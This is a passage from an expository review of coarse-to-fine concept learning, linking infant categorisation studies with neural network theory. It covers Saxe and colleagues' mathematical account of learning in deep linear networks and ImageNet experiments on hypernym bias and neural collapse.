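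In training, the word *hammer* always came with the features of a hammer, while the word *tool* came sometimes with those of a hammer and sometimes with those of a wrench or a screwdriver. Features that most tools share therefore occurred often with *tool*, but *used for pounding nails* occurred with it only occasionally. In this network, a superordinate concept differs from a basic-level one only in how consistently its features occur with its name. The categories also don't have to form a neat hierarchy. *Cat*, for example, belongs to *animal*, *mammal*, *pet* and *predator*.

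O'Connor and colleagues compared the trained network with adults. The network accounted for people's judgments of how typical each member of a category is, and for how quickly they confirm facts such as that vegetables are nutritious. It also explained why reading a superordinate name speeds up the recognition of typical and atypical members equally, which other theories had not predicted.

These comparisons concern how adults use concepts, so they provide little evidence about which concepts children learn first. They show that a system can handle both levels without storing a hierarchy, though people may still store one. *Structured models of semantic cognition* (2008), a commentary on Rogers and McClelland's theory, argues that models with explicit categories and taxonomies can account for many of the same findings.

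### Who chooses the features

A modeller who lists the properties of things also decides how alike the things are. An infant could not observe some of the properties in the Rumelhart network, such as *is living*. Rogers and McClelland reply that the network would learn in exactly the same way if every property had a meaningless code instead of a name, because only the overlap between items' properties matters.

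But the modeller also chooses the overlap. If the list omitted everything that all animals share and everything that all plants share, nothing in the data would lead the network to group birds with fish rather than with trees. Quinn and Johnson reduced this freedom by measuring pictures, although they chose what to measure. They argue that any reasonable description would make two mammals more alike than a mammal and a chair. O'Connor and colleagues reduced it further by using other people's lists, but adults list what they know, which may differ greatly from what an infant notices.

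The objection applies less to networks that learn their own features directly from photographs. One such network, AlexNet, matched the infant brain recordings even when trained without category labels. But that comparison used fully trained networks, so it does not show whether they learned broad distinctions first.

### Appearance and meaning

Mandler objects that a network can learn what animals look like without having any concept of an animal. She cites an early network by McClelland and Rumelhart as an example of how perceptual categories might form, but she thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained how such categories could later turn into concepts.

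Quinn and Johnson suggest a partial answer. Their fourth network formed both a perceptual grouping (mammals and furniture) and an arbitrary one, which they liken to Mandler's perceptual and conceptual categories. The comparison is weak because the cats, elephants, chairs and beds in an arbitrary class share only a name, whereas Mandler's concept of an animal is an idea of what animals do.

The Rumelhart network comes closer, because it learns about behaviour as well as appearance. In this network, a feature that reliably occurs with many others gains influence over the representations. This suggests that infants might pay attention to legs because things with legs also move by themselves and have faces. If so, an infant who sorts toys by their legs may be using some knowledge of what animals are like.

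However, the researchers give the network *can move* as a ready-made output, while an infant has to extract it from watching things happen. *Some suggested additions to the semantic cognition model* (2008), another commentary, praises the theory's account of early concepts but points out that the model also does not distinguish implicit from explicit knowledge, so it cannot explain why people become aware of some regularities and not others. The later brain recordings don't settle the matter either, because they show that the infant visual cortex groups things that look like animals, which Mandler never disputed.

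### From concrete to abstract

Colunga and Smith (2003) argue in *The emergence of abstract ideas* that abstract knowledge comes from generalizing over particular cases. This seems to contradict Mandler, who says the idea that concepts develop from concrete to abstract "has it the wrong way around".

Colunga and Smith's main example is the difference between objects and substances. Two-year-olds who hear a new name for a solid thing extend it to things of the same shape, but they extend a name for a non-solid, such as face cream, to things of the same material. This difference grows steadily stronger between 18 and 36 months. The researchers trained a network on patterns that followed the regularities in the first 300 nouns children learn, where names mostly go with shape for solids and with material for non-solids. When they gave the network new shapes and materials, it made the same distinction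 as the children.

They also noticed that only one of these nouns, *egg*, covers both solids and non-solids. The trained network did not extend a solid's name to a non-solid of the same shape. Children aged 30 to 36 months also showed no preference for the matching shape when it was made of something like shaving cream.

These results are good evidence that children can learn a general rule from particular words, but they don't conflict with coarse-to-fine learning. The Rumelhart network also learns only from particular items, such as robins and oaks, and it still learns the broadest distinction first. Colunga and Smith's rule is about how names work, and a child could tell solids from non-solids long before learning that the difference matters for names.

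Another of their examples even goes from broad to narrow. Thirteen-month-olds accept a musical tone as the name of an object, but 20-month-olds accept only words. The infant studies are also evidence against the idea that all broad categories are generalizations over named ones, because infants distinguish animals from other things many months before they learn the names of either.

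## Mathematical theory of coarse-to-fine learning

Rogers and McClelland's network learned distinctions in nearly the order of how strong the patterns behind them were in its training data, strongest first. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) derived this order for a simpler network, using equations that describe what the network knows at every moment of training. Broad patterns are stronger than narrow ones in most taxonomies, so the network learns them first. The equations also show when it should learn a narrow distinction first.

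### A network simple enough to solve

The network is linear, meaning that each unit's activity is a weighted sum of the activities that feed into it. An input x passes through one matrix of weights, W₁, to a hidden layer and through another, W₂, to the outputs, so the prediction is W₂W₁x. The product of two matrices is itself a matrix, so a network with only one layer of weights could make all the same predictions, though it would learn them differently.

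Saxe and colleagues' smallest example has four items and seven features.

| Feature | canary | salmon | oak | rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| move | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| fly | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| swim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As in the Rumelhart network, each item has its own input unit, an arrangement called one-hot coding. Training adjusts both sets of weights to reduce the squared error. If the adjustments are small, the network processes every item many times before its weights change much, so learning depends on the table as a whole.

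### Breaking the table into modes

Singular value decomposition, a standard technique in linear algebra, breaks any table of numbers into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the items with a pattern across the features, and its singular value measures how strongly the two patterns are paired in the data. Adding up the modes, each multiplied by its singular value, gives back the original table.

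For this table, the singular values follow from counting shared features. Each item has three features. It shares two of them with the other member of its class (the canary and the salmon both grow and move) and one with each item in the other class. We can find a pattern's singular value by starting from an item marked +, adding the number of features it shares with each item marked +, including itself, subtracting the number it shares with each item marked −, and taking the square root of the result.

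| Mode | canary | salmon | oak | rose | Sum | Singular value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all items | + | + | + | + | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 2.65 |
| animal–plant | + | + | − | − | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 1.73 |
| canary–salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |
| oak–rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 |

The all-items mode describes the average item, mainly that it grows. The animal–plant mode links the animals to *move* and the plants to *roots*. It links the animals half as strongly to *fly* and *swim*, because each is true of one animal and no plant. This mode is stronger than the canary–salmon mode because it helps predict the features of all four items instead of two.

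### How quickly the network learns a mode

During training, the network's predictions contain these same modes at less than full strength. Let *a* be the current strength of a mode and *s* its singular value, so that the network has fully learned the mode when *a* = *s*. The strength *a* is the product of two parts, *c* in the first layer of weights and *d* in the second. Training changes them at the rates

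τ d*c*/d*t* = *d*(*s* − *cd*) and τ d*d*/d*t* = *c*(*s* − *cd*),

where *t* counts passes through the data and τ is a constant that is larger when the adjustments are smaller. The rate for each layer depends on the strength of the other, because a change in one layer affects the output only through the other. If both start small, they remain roughly equal, and the two equations combine into

τ d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*).

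The solution, for a starting strength *a*₀, is

*a*(*t*) = *s*e^(2*st*/τ) / (e^(2*st*/τ) − 1 + *s*/*a*₀).

This is an S-shaped curve. At first *a* is tiny and grows exponentially at a rate proportional to *s*, and the growth levels off as *a* approaches *s*. Early on, the animal–plant mode doubles every 0.20τ and the canary–salmon mode every 0.35τ. Because both start near zero, the animal–plant mode is nearly complete before the canary–salmon mode has much effect.

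The time a mode takes to grow from a small strength ε to within ε of its final value is approximately

*t* = (τ/*s*) ln(*s*/ε).

In a network with a single layer of weights, a mode's strength *b* instead follows τ d*b*/d*t* = *s* − *b*. The mode's growth rate is not multiplied by its current strength, so every mode closes the same fraction of its remaining gap in each unit of time. The learning time is τ ln(*s*/ε). The table compares the two networks for ε = 0.001.

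| Mode | Two layers of weights | One layer of weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all items | 3.0τ | 7.9τ |
| animal–plant | 4.3τ | 7.5τ |
| canary–salmon | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |
| oak–rose | 6.9τ | 6.9τ |

The one-layer network learns all the modes at almost the same time. Stronger modes take slightly longer only because they have further to go to come within 0.001 of their final value. Both networks learn from the same data, so the coarse-to-fine order requires depth as well as a taxonomy in the data. Saxe and colleagues also extended the solution to networks with more hidden layers.

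### How the representations divide

The equations also give the hidden layer's pattern for each item. The pattern has one coordinate for each mode, which grows with the square root of *a*. The distances between patterns, which Rogers and McClelland had to measure in a simulation, can therefore be calculated directly from the learning curves. The table lists these distances for a starting strength of 0.001, along with the network's output for the feature *fly* when the input is *salmon*.

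| Time | Animal–plant mode learned | Canary–salmon mode learned | Distance from canary to oak | Distance from canary to salmon | Output for "salmon can fly" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1τ | 2% | 1% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2τ | 37% | 5% | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 3τ | 95% | 29% | 1.39 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 4τ | 100% | 75% | 1.57 | 1.22 | 0.13 |
| 6τ | 100% | 99% | 1.65 | 1.41 | 0.00 |

The network's representation of the canary separates from that of the oak first and from that of the salmon later. This progressive differentiation is derived here from the data and the learning rule, without running a simulation.

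In the last column, the network's output for whether a salmon can fly rises to about 0.38 shortly after 2.5τ, then returns to zero, even though no training example shows a salmon flying. This happens because the output is a sum over modes. One item in four can fly, so the all-items mode contributes 0.25 for every item. One animal in two can fly, so the animal–plant mode adds another 0.25 for the salmon. The canary–salmon mode contributes −0.5, which cancels the other two, but it is learned later. Until then, the network treats the salmon as a typical animal.

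Saxe and colleagues compare this with false beliefs that children cannot have learned from experience, such as the belief that worms have bones. The comparison is suggestive, since a child who knows that most animals have bones but knows little about worms would make the same mistake. The one-layer network never makes such errors, because all its modes grow in proportion to one another and their contributions for the salmon always cancel.

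The network also generalizes more narrowly as it learns. Suppose it learns one new fact about the canary partway through training, and only the weights from the hidden layer to the new feature change. The network then extends the fact to another item in proportion to the overlap between that item's hidden pattern and the canary's. If it learns the fact at 2τ, its output for the new feature is 0.94 for the salmon and 0.57 for the oak. At 3τ the outputs are 0.76 and 0.21, and at the end of training they are 0.37 and 0.14. Mandler and McDonough's imitation experiments with household objects showed a similar narrowing.

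### From four items to a whole taxonomy

Four hand-picked items might be a special case, so Saxe and colleagues also analysed a family of taxonomies that imitates evolution. Each feature starts as present or absent at the root of a tree and has a small chance of flipping along each branch between the root and the items. Items with a more recent common ancestor therefore share more features. They proved that the modes of such data match the branches of the tree and that broader divisions always have larger singular values than narrower ones.

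They also calculated that when each branching point has many branches and every level adds equally to similarity, the time to learn a level is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of branching points at that level. With four branches at each point, each level would take about twice as long as the one above it, so in a deep taxonomy narrow distinctions take much longer to learn than broad ones.

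However, modes do not have to follow a taxonomy. Saxe and colleagues added one feature to their small table, shared by the canary and the rose, which might be *brightly coloured*. The animal–plant mode keeps its singular value of 1.73, but the next strongest mode, at 1.36, now separates the canary and the rose from the salmon and the oak. Real animals have many properties that cut across biological classes, such as being male or a predator. The theory predicts that a network will learn these in order of strength too, so it may learn a distinction outside the taxonomy before some of those within it.

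### How coherent a category must be

To learn *animal* early, a network must be able to find the category among many irrelevant items and features. This seems circular, because deciding which items belong to the category requires knowing which features matter, and vice versa. Saxe and colleagues show that a linear network finds the members and the relevant features at the same time if the category is coherent enough.

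Take a set of N_o items and N_f features in which most features occur at random with probability *q*. Within it is a category of K_o items that have K_f characteristic features with a higher probability *p*. The signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = (*p* − *q*)² / [*q*(1 − *q*)], and the coherence of the category is

C = SNR × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

If a category's coherence C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category at all, however long it trains. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 items and 1,600 features, and a feature occurs in 40 percent of cases inside the category and 10 percent outside it. The SNR is then 0.3² / (0.1 × 0.9) = 1. The network can learn a category of 40 items and 40 features, which has a coherence of (40 × 40)/√(1,000 × 1,600) = 1.26, but not one of 30 items and 30 features, which has a coherence of (30 × 30)/√(1,000 × 1,600) = 0.71.

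Saxe and colleagues say the network can easily learn the 40-by-40 category, which seems optimistic. Their formulas put the match between the category the network finds and the true one below 0.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A category of 60 items and 60 features would reach about 0.8. The threshold is exact only for very large sets of items and features, and the formula applies to separate categories, not nested ones.

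The strength of a mode, unlike cue validity, depends on how many members a category has. Feathers predict *bird* equally well whether there are four kinds of bird or four hundred, so the number of members does not affect the cue validity of feathers. But if a group of K items all share F features and have nothing else in common with anything, their mode has a singular value of √(KF). In the earlier example, where *bird* beat *animal* on cue validity, eight animals shared moving and eating, which on their own would give √16 = 4. Four birds shared feathers, wings and a beak, which would give √12 ≈ 3.5. *Animal* has fewer common features but a stronger mode because it has more members. This explains how a linear network could learn *animal* first even though *bird* is the more informative category.

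### When narrow distinctions come first

The counting rule for the four-item table also shows when the order reverses. Let *a* now stand for an item's similarity to itself, *b* for its similarity to the other member of its class, and *c* for its similarity to each item in the other class. The broad mode has a strength of *a* + *b* − 2*c*, and the narrow modes have a strength of *a* − *b*. These are squared singular values, which have the same order as the singular values themselves. The narrow distinction is stronger when

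*a* − *b* > *a* + *b* − 2*c*, which simplifies to *b* < *c*.

The network therefore learns the narrow distinction first only if members of the same class are less alike than members of different classes. In the worked example, *b* is 2 and *c* is 1, so the network learns the broad distinction first.

This condition can hold in a larger taxonomy if neighbouring categories have opposite features. In a simple example, two superordinate categories each contain two basic-level categories of two items. Each item has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to the other item in its basic-level category, −0.3 to each item in the neighbouring basic-level category and 0 to everything else. The superordinate division then has a strength of 1 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, the basic-level divisions 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, and the subordinate ones 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The network would learn the basic level first, then the superordinate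 and finally the subordinate. Mervis and Crisafi found the same order when children sorted invented objects.

Saxe and colleagues suggest that this kind of structure might explain the basic-level advantage. This is not very convincing for natural categories, because a bird and a fish differ in many ways but share much more with each other than either does with a chair. The condition might hold for a learner who considered only the features that distinguish neighbouring categories, as someone choosing between two names might. Saxe and colleagues also mention two simpler explanations: experiments on naming involve older children than experiments on early categories, and people use some names more often than others.

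Unequal frequencies can reverse the order more easily, because the features of a more frequent item carry more weight in the training data. Suppose the network is trained on the canary five times as often as on each of the other items in the four-item table. The strongest mode then represents the canary almost entirely, with a weight of 1 for the canary, 0.14 for the salmon and 0.07 for each plant. The network separates the canary from the salmon while the salmon and the oak still have nearly the same pattern. Similarly, an infant who lives with a dog might learn to tell dogs from other animals unusually early.

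Frequent contact with a whole class has a milder effect. If the network is trained on both animals three times as often as on the plants, it still separates animals from plants first. But the canary–salmon mode now has a singular value of 3, while the oak–rose mode remains at 1. The network learns to tell the canary from the salmon before it has learned most of what plants have in common. This fits Mandler's explanation of why Californian infants separate cars from motorcycles so early. The modes no longer develop independently when the frequencies are unequal, so these numbers are only a guide to early training.

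### What the proof assumes

The derivation assumes that all weights start small, so the network begins with almost no knowledge. Saxe and colleagues state that learning can proceed very differently in a network that starts with some knowledge. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) gives an example using the same kind of item-and-feature task. Networks trained by ordinary gradient descent learned the broad categories first, and so did networks trained by a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful networks. But when simulated evolution had shaped their starting conditions, networks trained by gradient descent separated all levels of the taxonomy at once.

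That result matters for infants because they may not start from nothing either, as O'Doherty and colleagues suggested of the two-month-olds they scanned. An infant brain with useful starting connections could therefore learn from the same world as a blank network, but in a different order.

The proof also assumes that the network is linear. Saxe and colleagues' equations reproduce the course of learning in Rogers and McClelland's nonlinear network quite closely, but this match doesn't prove that the theory holds for nonlinear networks. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the analysis of modes towards networks of ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged, using a similar dataset in which a canary can grow, move and fly. Other researchers study how networks with small starting weights learn in stages, with long plateaus in the error followed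 by sudden drops. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) notes proofs of this pattern for some linear networks, and for nonlinear networks with two layers and particular training data. Proving it for the whole course of training in deeper networks was still an open problem.

One-hot inputs are the least realistic assumption for anything that learns by sight, since a cat looks more like a dog than a chair even before the learner knows anything about them. Replacing the one-hot inputs with patterns that are all equally dissimilar changes nothing. In a special case with similar inputs, Saxe and colleagues found that the similarity speeds up learning if it matches the distinctions the network has to make and slows it down otherwise. Animals mostly look alike in ways that furniture does not, so photographs could strengthen the usual coarse-to-fine order. But bats look like birds and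 dolphins look like fish, which would make some distinctions harder.

### How concepts become consistent directions

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) went some way beyond linear networks in *How are linear representations learned?*, where they solved the dynamics of what they call abstraction. Suppose a network sees red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting its average pattern for red circles from its average pattern for red squares gives a direction for "square rather than circle", and the blue shapes give another. Abstraction, α, is the cosine of the angle between these directions. It is 1 if they are parallel, so that the network represents shape the same way whatever the colour, and 0 if they are at right angles.

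Two modes determine α. A shape mode separates squares from circles, and an interaction mode captures whatever is peculiar to particular combinations of shape and colour. Let ν be the strength of the interaction mode divided by that of the shape mode, with one value for the inputs and another for the targets, which are the correct outputs. In a linear network with one hidden layer, α ends at

α = [1 − √(ν_inputs × ν_targets)] / [1 + √(ν_inputs × ν_targets)].

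The final value of α does not depend on the starting weights, but the way α changes during training does. If the shape mode is stronger in the data as a whole, a network with very small starting weights learns it well before the interaction mode. Meanwhile, α comes close to 1 and can stay there for a long time before falling as the network learns the peculiarities. As in the salmon case, the network applies a general pattern too widely until it has learned the exceptions.

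Greater depth also brings the α of a linear network's last hidden layer closer to that of the targets. If the inputs have an α of 0 and the targets an α of 0.8, a network with one hidden layer ends with an α of 0.50, and one with four hidden layers ends with 0.71 in its last hidden layer.

Yang and colleagues also analysed nonlinear networks with one very wide hidden layer. Networks whose units have a smooth S-shaped response behaved much like linear ones, while networks of ReLU units depended more on the inputs and less on the targets. For both types, the researchers proved that the nonlinearity never increases a positive α and generally reduces it. They tested this in Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, by removing the nonlinearity from the block just before the patterns they measured. This raised α for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, such as the difference between an English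 word and its Spanish equivalent, but simple classifiers that read out these concepts improved by only about one percentage point on average.

The new solutions add further evidence that small starting weights make a network learn strong general patterns before weaker specific ones. They do not extend the proof about *animal* and *bird* to modern networks, because they concern two concepts that cross each other, like shape and colour, instead of categories nested inside one another. They also assume that the output weights adapt much faster than the other weights, and Yang and colleagues name deep nonlinear networks as a case they could not solve.

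### Parts and wholes

Networks have to learn hierarchies of parts as well as taxonomies, which are hierarchies of kinds. In a hierarchy of parts, edges make up an eye and eyes are part of a face. "Low-level" here means small and simple rather than narrow, as in a taxonomy, and the order of learning can look quite different.

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied hierarchies of parts using artificial data from their Random Hierarchy Model. A program replaces a class with a short string of high-level features, as one might divide a picture into face, body and background. It then replaces each feature with a string of lower-level ones, and so on for L levels. Every class and feature has *m* alternative strings, or synonyms, which the researchers choose at random when they set up the task. The network sees only the lowest-level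 features and has to identify the class.

With eight classes, three levels, strings of two features and eight synonyms for each, there are nearly 17 million possible inputs. Deep networks needed about as many training examples as the number of classes multiplied by *m*^L, which here is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Two-layer networks, tested on smaller tasks, needed a substantial fraction of all possible inputs.

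The formula follows from how a network can learn which strings are synonyms. Two strings that stand for the same higher-level feature occur equally often with each class, so a network can group them by their association with the classes. Any one low-level string is only weakly associated with a class, because L random choices separate them. The strength of this association is about √(*mv*/*m*^L), where *v* is the number of different features at each level. With P examples and *n* classes, chance variation is about √(*nmv*/P), so the association exceeds it once P exceeds *nm*^L. When the researchers removed these associations from the data, even deep networks did little better than guessing after training on more than 90 percent of the possible inputs.

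Cagnetta and colleagues found that such a network learned the synonyms at every level with about the same number of examples, rather than learning the small parts first and the class last. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) identifies the lowest level as the hardest step, because it is furthest from the class label. Once a network can group the lowest-level strings, the remaining task has one level fewer and needs fewer examples, so the network already has enough data for it. The network must know the parts to recognise the class, but it does not learn them from a smaller training set. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep networks can exploit this kind of structure, a claim the earlier work had supported with experiments and approximate arguments.

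Networks learn in a clear order, from small parts to larger wholes, when they predict a missing symbol instead of a class. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) trained networks to predict the last symbol in a string from the symbols before it. Symbols in the same small part are more strongly correlated than symbols connected only through a larger whole. Weaker correlations take more examples to detect, and each further level requires *m*² times as many. With eight synonyms (*m* = 8) and 32 symbols, the formula gives about 340 examples for the lowest level, 22,000 for the next and 1.4 million for the highest. The networks' error fell in steps as the training set grew, consistent with these predictions.

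These thresholds are numbers of different training examples, whereas Saxe and colleagues measure training time on the same small table, so the two theories predict different kinds of order. In both theories, a network first learns whatever is most strongly correlated with what it has to predict. The strongest correlations usually come from the broadest classes when the network predicts the features of animals and plants, but they come from the nearest symbols when it predicts the next symbol. Both hierarchies are present when a network learns to classify photographs. It might need to detect edges and textures before it can recognise any animal, yet still separate animals from furniture before dogs from cats.

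## Training experiments with vision networks

The theory applies to linear networks with one-hot inputs. Networks that classify photographs are nonlinear and take pixels as input, but they also learn broad classes first. However, most of the evidence compares broad classes with a mixture of basic-level and subordinate ones, so it is less certain that these networks learn *animal* before *dog*.

### Scoring one network at several levels

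In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) trained four networks on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Three (ResNet-50, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V3) were convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. The fourth, ViT-B/16, was a transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a database that arranges words by how general they are. *Dog* is a hypernym, or broader term, for *bulldog*. The researchers therefore call the tendency to learn broad classes first "hypernym bias".

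The networks learned only the 1,000 narrow labels. To score them at a broader level, the researchers checked which of three classes each network's best guess for a picture fell into: artefacts (522 of the labels), animals (398) or everything else (80). A network that mistakes a bulldog for a spitz still gets the broad class right.

With only three possible answers, a network will often be right by luck. If it guessed in proportion to class sizes, it would be right 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.080² = 44 percent of the time. The researchers therefore also scored the networks on three random groups of the same sizes, in which dogs, trucks and mushrooms could fall in the same group. The table shows the final accuracies, in percent.

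| Network | 1,000 classes | Three broad classes | Three random groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 79.0 | 97.7 | 87.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 96.3 | 83.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6 | 97.1 | 86.3 |
| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6 | 97.2 | 86.3 |

The scores for random groups follow from the scores for the 1,000 classes. If a network names a proportion *p* of the pictures correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to the groups, it will get *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.44 of the groups right. For ResNet-50, this gives 0.79 + 0.21 × 0.44 = 0.88, almost exactly the observed score.

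Malashin and colleagues compared learning speeds by counting the epochs (passes through the training pictures) a network needed to reach 95 percent of its own best accuracy. ResNet-50 took 6 epochs for the real broad classes and 64 for the random groups. After 6 epochs it was therefore putting about 93 percent of pictures in the right broad class. If its mistakes had been unrelated to these classes, it would have needed to name 87 percent of the pictures correctly to reach 93 percent, and it did not name that many correctly even after 200 epochs, so most of its early mistakes must have been within the right broad class.

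The random groups control for the number and size of the classes, but not for how similar their members look. Animals share more visible features with one another than the members of a random group do. The theory attributes the early learning of broad classes to these shared features, so the result supports the theory. It does not show that networks favour high levels of a taxonomy as such.

The networks' accuracy on the broad classes kept rising slowly until the end of training. ResNet-18 finished with an error rate of 3.7 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the larger ResNet-50.

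The researchers found the same order in two other datasets, though less clearly. CIFAR-100 consists of small pictures in 100 classes, which are grouped into 20 broader ones. A ResNet-18 trained on it improved faster on the broader classes than on random groups, but the difference was smaller than with ImageNet. DBPedia consists of texts in 14 classes, which the researchers grouped into five. The language model BERT misclassified 0.37 percent of the texts when scored on the real groups and 0.48 percent when scored on random ones, and the difference appeared early in training. But BERT had already learned from a large amount of other text, so this experiment shows how it adapted its knowledge to a new task, not the order in which it first acquired it.

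### Where the basic level fits in

ImageNet's 1,000 classes come from different levels of a taxonomy. About 120 are dog breeds, which are subordinate categories, while others are basic-level. The comparison between 6 and 64 epochs therefore shows that ResNet-50 separated animals from artefacts before it learned a mixture of basic-level and subordinate distinctions. It could have learned *dog* as early as *animal* and learned the breeds in the remaining epochs.

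Malashin and colleagues also divided just the animals into different numbers of groups, which gives some idea of the steps in between. The table shows how many epochs ResNet-50 took to reach 95 percent of its best accuracy.

| How the animals were grouped | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups | 7 groups | 8 groups | 18 groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| by WordNet | 6 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 25 | 48 |
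| at random | 46 | 96 | 105 | 109 | 114 | 114 |

Broader groups came first here too, but no column corresponds to the basic level. The 18 groups include a basic-level category (*domestic cat*), a broader one (*reptile*) and a narrower one (*terrier*).

CIFAR-100 comes closer than ImageNet to comparing superordinate with basic-level categories, because most of its classes are basic-level, such as *chair*, *bed* and *table* within household furniture. The smaller effect in CIFAR-100 suggests that networks learn superordinate categories only modestly earlier than basic-level ones. Malashin and colleagues offer two other reasons for the smaller effect. Some of the broader classes are poorly defined, with vehicles split between two of them, and each broader class contains only five narrow ones. The second reason implies that the large effect in ImageNet depends partly on how finely its makers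 divided the animals.

A more direct test could use the basic-level categories that Wang and Cottrell (2015) identified in ImageNet for *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition*. They asked online workers to judge whether each of 1,860 ImageNet categories was subordinate, basic or superordinate, and settled some disagreements by hand. This gave 308 basic-level categories, with 118 of the original classes merged into *dog*. Researchers could score saved checkpoints on these categories, on a few superordinate ones and on random groups of matching sizes, which Malashin and colleagues did not do.

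The number of dog pictures could also distort the order. Dogs make up more than a tenth of ImageNet's pictures, and the theory predicts that a network will separate a very frequent category early. In *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018) found a sign of this in a network trained on Wang and Cottrell's 308 categories. Its representations formed three main branches: artificial things, natural things and dogs. The researchers attribute the separate dog branch to the number of dog pictures. They examined only the finished network, so the result doesn't show when the dog category separated.

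### Two explanations that failed

The early layers of a convolutional network settle sooner than the later ones. This could explain why networks learn broad classes first, if the early layers were enough to recognise an animal. To test the idea, Malashin and colleagues trained simple classifiers (linear probes) to identify pictures from the activity of a single layer. At every checkpoint they tried, the last layers gave the best results for both the narrow classes and the three broad ones, and no intermediate layer did as well as the top one.

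The other explanation concerns spatial frequency, or how fine the detail in an image is. Blurring a picture removes the high frequencies, which carry edges and texture, and leaves the low frequencies, which carry large areas of light and dark. *Object categorization in finer levels requires higher spatial frequencies* (2017) reports that people rely mainly on low frequencies to make superordinate judgements and need higher ones for basic-level and subordinate ones. If networks learned to use low frequencies first, they would learn broad classes first. The idea is especially attractive because young infants have blurred vision.

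If this were right, blurring the test pictures should harm performance less early in training than late. Malashin and colleagues compared ResNet-50 after 10 and 195 epochs, and ViT-B/16 after 5 and 140. Neither network relied more on low frequencies at the earlier checkpoint, whether it was scored on broad classes or narrow ones.

Malashin and colleagues conclude that hypernym bias is a distinct phenomenon, but their tests rule out only two of the possible explanations. Their interpretation is that features shared by many classes are active more often, so the units that detect them learn faster. This is close to Rogers and McClelland's explanation for small networks, and neither test result counts against it.

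### How the hierarchy fades

A classifier's labels contain no hierarchy, so training penalizes mistaking a bulldog for a spitz as much as mistaking it for a truck. The hierarchy in the network's representations comes from the pictures, and training on the labels for long enough can partly erase it.

Papyan, Han and Donoho described the end point of this process in 2020 and called it neural collapse. It occurs in the last hidden layer of a network that keeps training after it gets nearly every training picture right. All the pictures in one class come to produce almost the same pattern of activity, and the average patterns of the classes become equally far apart, so the bulldog's pattern is as far from the spitz's as from the truck's. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two averages, measured from the overall average, approaches −1/(C − 1). For four classes this is −1/3, and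 the averages lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. For 1,000 classes it is about −0.001, so any two averages are nearly at right angles.

Malashin and colleagues looked for collapse in a larger network, a ResNet-152, which they trained for 350 epochs until its accuracy on the training pictures was nearly 100 percent. Some signs of collapse, such as shrinking differences between pictures in the same class, appeared earlier for the three broad classes than for the original 1,000. But the three broad classes never became equally spaced, and collapse was only moderate even for the original classes. The average patterns of related classes were still close together in the last epoch, although the hierarchy was fading.

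They measured the rise and fall of the hierarchy more directly in ResNet-50. For each pair of classes, they compared the distance between the network's representations with the number of steps between the two classes in WordNet. The correlation rose quickly in the first five epochs, peaked near 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, and then declined. It was weaker in the lower layers throughout.

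The decline probably isn't neural collapse, because the researchers trained ResNet-50 on randomly altered pictures, and adding mirror images alone prevented collapse in the ResNet-152 experiment. Training on the same labels may still push related classes apart in both networks. Either way, how closely a network's categories match a human taxonomy depends partly on when researchers stop training it.

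### Choosing the order for the network

Other researchers have imposed an order of learning instead of observing one. Their experiments test how that order affects a network, so they don't show which order the network would follow by itself. Most of the networks are small or old by current standards.

Wang and Cottrell started from the view that children learn basic-level categories first. They trained AlexNet on their 308 basic-level categories for 400,000 steps and then on ImageNet's 1,000 classes for another 400,000. The table compares the final top-5 accuracy on the 1,000 classes after different kinds of earlier training. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses.

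| Earlier training | Final top-5 accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| none | 80.13% |
| the same 1,000 classes | 81.16% |
| 305 other categories, chosen at random | 81.17% |
| 308 basic-level categories, with new output weights | 81.48% |
| 308 basic-level categories, keeping the output weights | 82.14% |

About half of the two-point gain came from longer training alone. Most of the rest depended on keeping the output weights, so that all 118 dog classes started with the weights the network had learned for *dog*. Wang and Cottrell call the gains small, but their network also did better than the standard one when they adapted it to two other image sets.

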